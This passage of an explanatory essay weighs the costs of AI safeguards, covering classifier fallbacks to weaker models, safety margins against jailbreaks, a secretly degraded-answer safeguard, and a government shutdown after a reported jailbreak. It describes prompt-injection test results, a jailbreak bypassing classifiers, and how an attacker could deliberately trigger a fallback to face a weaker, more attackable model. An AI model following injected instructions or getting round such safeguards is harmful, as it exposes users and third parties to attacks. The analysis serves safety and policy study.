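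Nobody knows *p* or *H* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. The two choices cost the same when *p* equals *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is $1 billion, that is about one in a billion, so closing would still be no worse even if the first row's estimate of *p* were 100 times too high. If *H* is $10,000, it is about one in 10,000, so closing would be better only if *p* were more than 1,000 times the second row's estimate.

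*H* should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *B* varies widely between users. A student can wait an hour for help with an essay, but a security team responding to a break-in may not be able to, so using one average for all users can lead to the wrong choice for both.

The costs also fall on different people. At a million requests an hour, closing for an hour in the first row costs about $1 million for certain, while staying open carries roughly a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion disaster. The developer loses customers if it closes, but strangers would bear most of the losses from a disaster. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore stay open too often.

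### A weaker model as a fallback

The same comparison applies when a filter is working but its result is uncertain. The larger *H* is, the smaller the chance of harm that justifies blocking a request. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but also added a third option, which was to pass a blocked request to a less capable model.

Fable 5 has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

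Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin and explains that it helps against jailbreaks as well as honest mistakes. Many jailbreaks shift what a classifier allows by only a little. If the classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, a small shift lets some of them through. If it also blocks a wide band of harmless requests, the same shift may get the attacker only a harmless answer.

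Speed was the other reason. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it chose to block too much at first and narrow the margin later.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varied widely between users. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus, so a biologist could hardly use Fable 5 for work, while a programmer might never have noticed the safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

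In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school-level biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. If so, most of the earlier fallbacks had not prevented any harm, though Anthropic couldn't have avoided them in June without a better classifier or a later release.

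The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since followed it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per coding session than they did with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from Anthropic now letting users look for vulnerabilities in source code, rather than from the safeguards becoming more precise.

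Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives some idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 hard technical tasks, the same model scored 60.9% without the safeguards and 55.8% with them. The tasks include computational biology and other scientific work, so the loss on ordinary office work is probably smaller. A fallback also isn't always available. On a test of desktop computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards were triggered and no other model took over.

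In return, the fallback limits what an attacker can gain. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. But Opus can still do some harm, and it may be easier to attack.

The security company Gray Swan tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Its automated attacker had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. With Anthropic's dedicated injection detectors turned off, 57% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. All of the successful attacks went through the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Turning the detectors on cut the overall success rate to 13%.

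The comparison may be unfair to Opus, because the classifier could have sent it the requests with the strongest attacks. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 known attacks, the fallback made no real difference, with attacks succeeding 0.06% of the time through Opus and 0.07% against Fable 5.1 directly. So the weakness appeared when the attacker had trained for the test, but not with a fixed list of attacks. It still matters, because an attacker who can trigger the classifier on purpose can choose to face the weaker model.

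Opus also answers some requests that the stronger model would have refused on its own. Because of this, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse with the fallback than without it in Anthropic's tests of general behaviour. Anthropic notes that the fallback models are less able to give dangerous help when they answer.

A fallback for flagged requests doesn't cover a crash, because a classifier that isn't running flags nothing. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic explains what happens when a classifier flags a request but not what happens when the classifier is down. Anthropic could treat every request as flagged and send it to Opus until the classifier recovers. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 work in two stages, which could make this less disruptive. A quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes on to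 a separate classifier model. If only the second stage crashed, the requests that looked related to cybersecurity would be the only ones that had to go to Opus.

A fallback is worthwhile when it costs less than both blocking the request and letting it through. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the $1 billion case the weaker model could still do $1 million of harm, and that its poorer answers cost each harmless user $0.20. If one request in ten million is harmful, the fallback costs about $0.30 per request: $0.10 in expected harm and $0.20 in lost quality. Blocking would cost $1, and letting the request through would cost $100.

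Blocking becomes cheaper than the fallback once more than about one request in 1.25 million is harmful. At one in 1,000, the fallback would cost about $1,000 per request, while blocking would still cost about $1. A developer might therefore use the fallback for the general public and refuse outright when an account is clearly probing for weaknesses. For the chatbot that can do only $10,000 of harm, the $0.20 lost by using the fallback is far more than the $0.001 cost of staying open, so the fallback is worse than staying open unless attackers are present.

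### Whether users can tell

Anthropic told users when Fable 5 switched to Opus, but at launch the model also had another safeguard. If someone used Fable 5 for certain work on developing advanced AI models, it would still answer, but Anthropic would secretly make the answer worse. According to the original system card, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

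Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic said it enforced the ban through the model because this "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". That explains the restriction better than it explains the secrecy. Anthropic probably kept the restriction secret because rule-breakers who can see a block know when to reword a request or open a new account.

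Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't (Fortune, 2026). Willison, who was also critical, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

The critics have the better argument, at least for a safeguard that makes mistakes. Someone who gets a refusal can try another tool, but someone who gets deliberately poor code may build on it, so a hidden false positive can do much more harm than a visible one. It is also harder to correct, because users don't report a block they can't see. Even customers the safeguard never affected would have reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

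Anthropic later revised the system card. The safeguard on AI development now sends requests to an Opus model, as the others do.

Visible blocks give attackers useful feedback, so the safeguard has to withstand people who learn from each refusal. Anthropic tests for this in one evaluation where an automated attacker can see when the classifiers have blocked it, return to an earlier point in the conversation, and make up to 400 calls to the model.

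Secrecy causes trouble when a safeguard fails open, too, as with the easily missed error from Microsoft's filter.

### Who can close the system

Even when a developer chooses its own default, someone else may be able to shut the system down. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations. The order, which took effect immediately, required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to continue. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

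This amounted to an access check failing closed, although Anthropic had never built the check. As with a broken check, it had to either admit people whose nationality nobody could verify or shut everyone out. Leaving the models open would have violated the order. Even the vetted organisations lost access to Mythos 5, perhaps because vetting an organisation doesn't establish the nationality of each person who works there. Some US organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but partners abroad were still waiting at the end of the month.

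According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. A government worried about foreign hackers has a reasonable case for cutting off access before investigating, since it can restore access but can't undo an attack.

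Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said the technique had worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Quartz (2026) reported that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

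If Anthropic is right, *H* was small and the order shut out every user for 19 days to prevent very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, several of them from other companies, so others could repeat the test. It also said the government's own AI testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed they were very strong. The government and Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order reviewing the evidence, so officials may not have had these comparisons when they issued the order.

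The suspension also changed the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users regained access to Fable 5 with a wider safety margin than before, meant to stop something Anthropic considered low-risk.

The closure did less damage than it could have because the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could fall back on those. The order also applied to only one company's products, whereas a regulator that signed licences for AI chips could stop every model running on them. A narrower lock would have helped more. If Anthropic had already been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the order without cutting off people the order didn't cover, although it would have had to collect identity documents from its users.

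Anthropic argues that governments also lack an agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them. The first two criteria are mostly about *H* and the last two mostly about *p*. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things.

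A shared scale wouldn't settle what to do before a jailbreak has been scored. Anthropic promises to start putting emergency measures in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, which leaves the model available until then. In June, the government closed access before the joint review. Closing first is better if attackers could do lasting damage within a few days, but if most alarms are false and a few days' access adds little danger, it is better to wait for confirmation.
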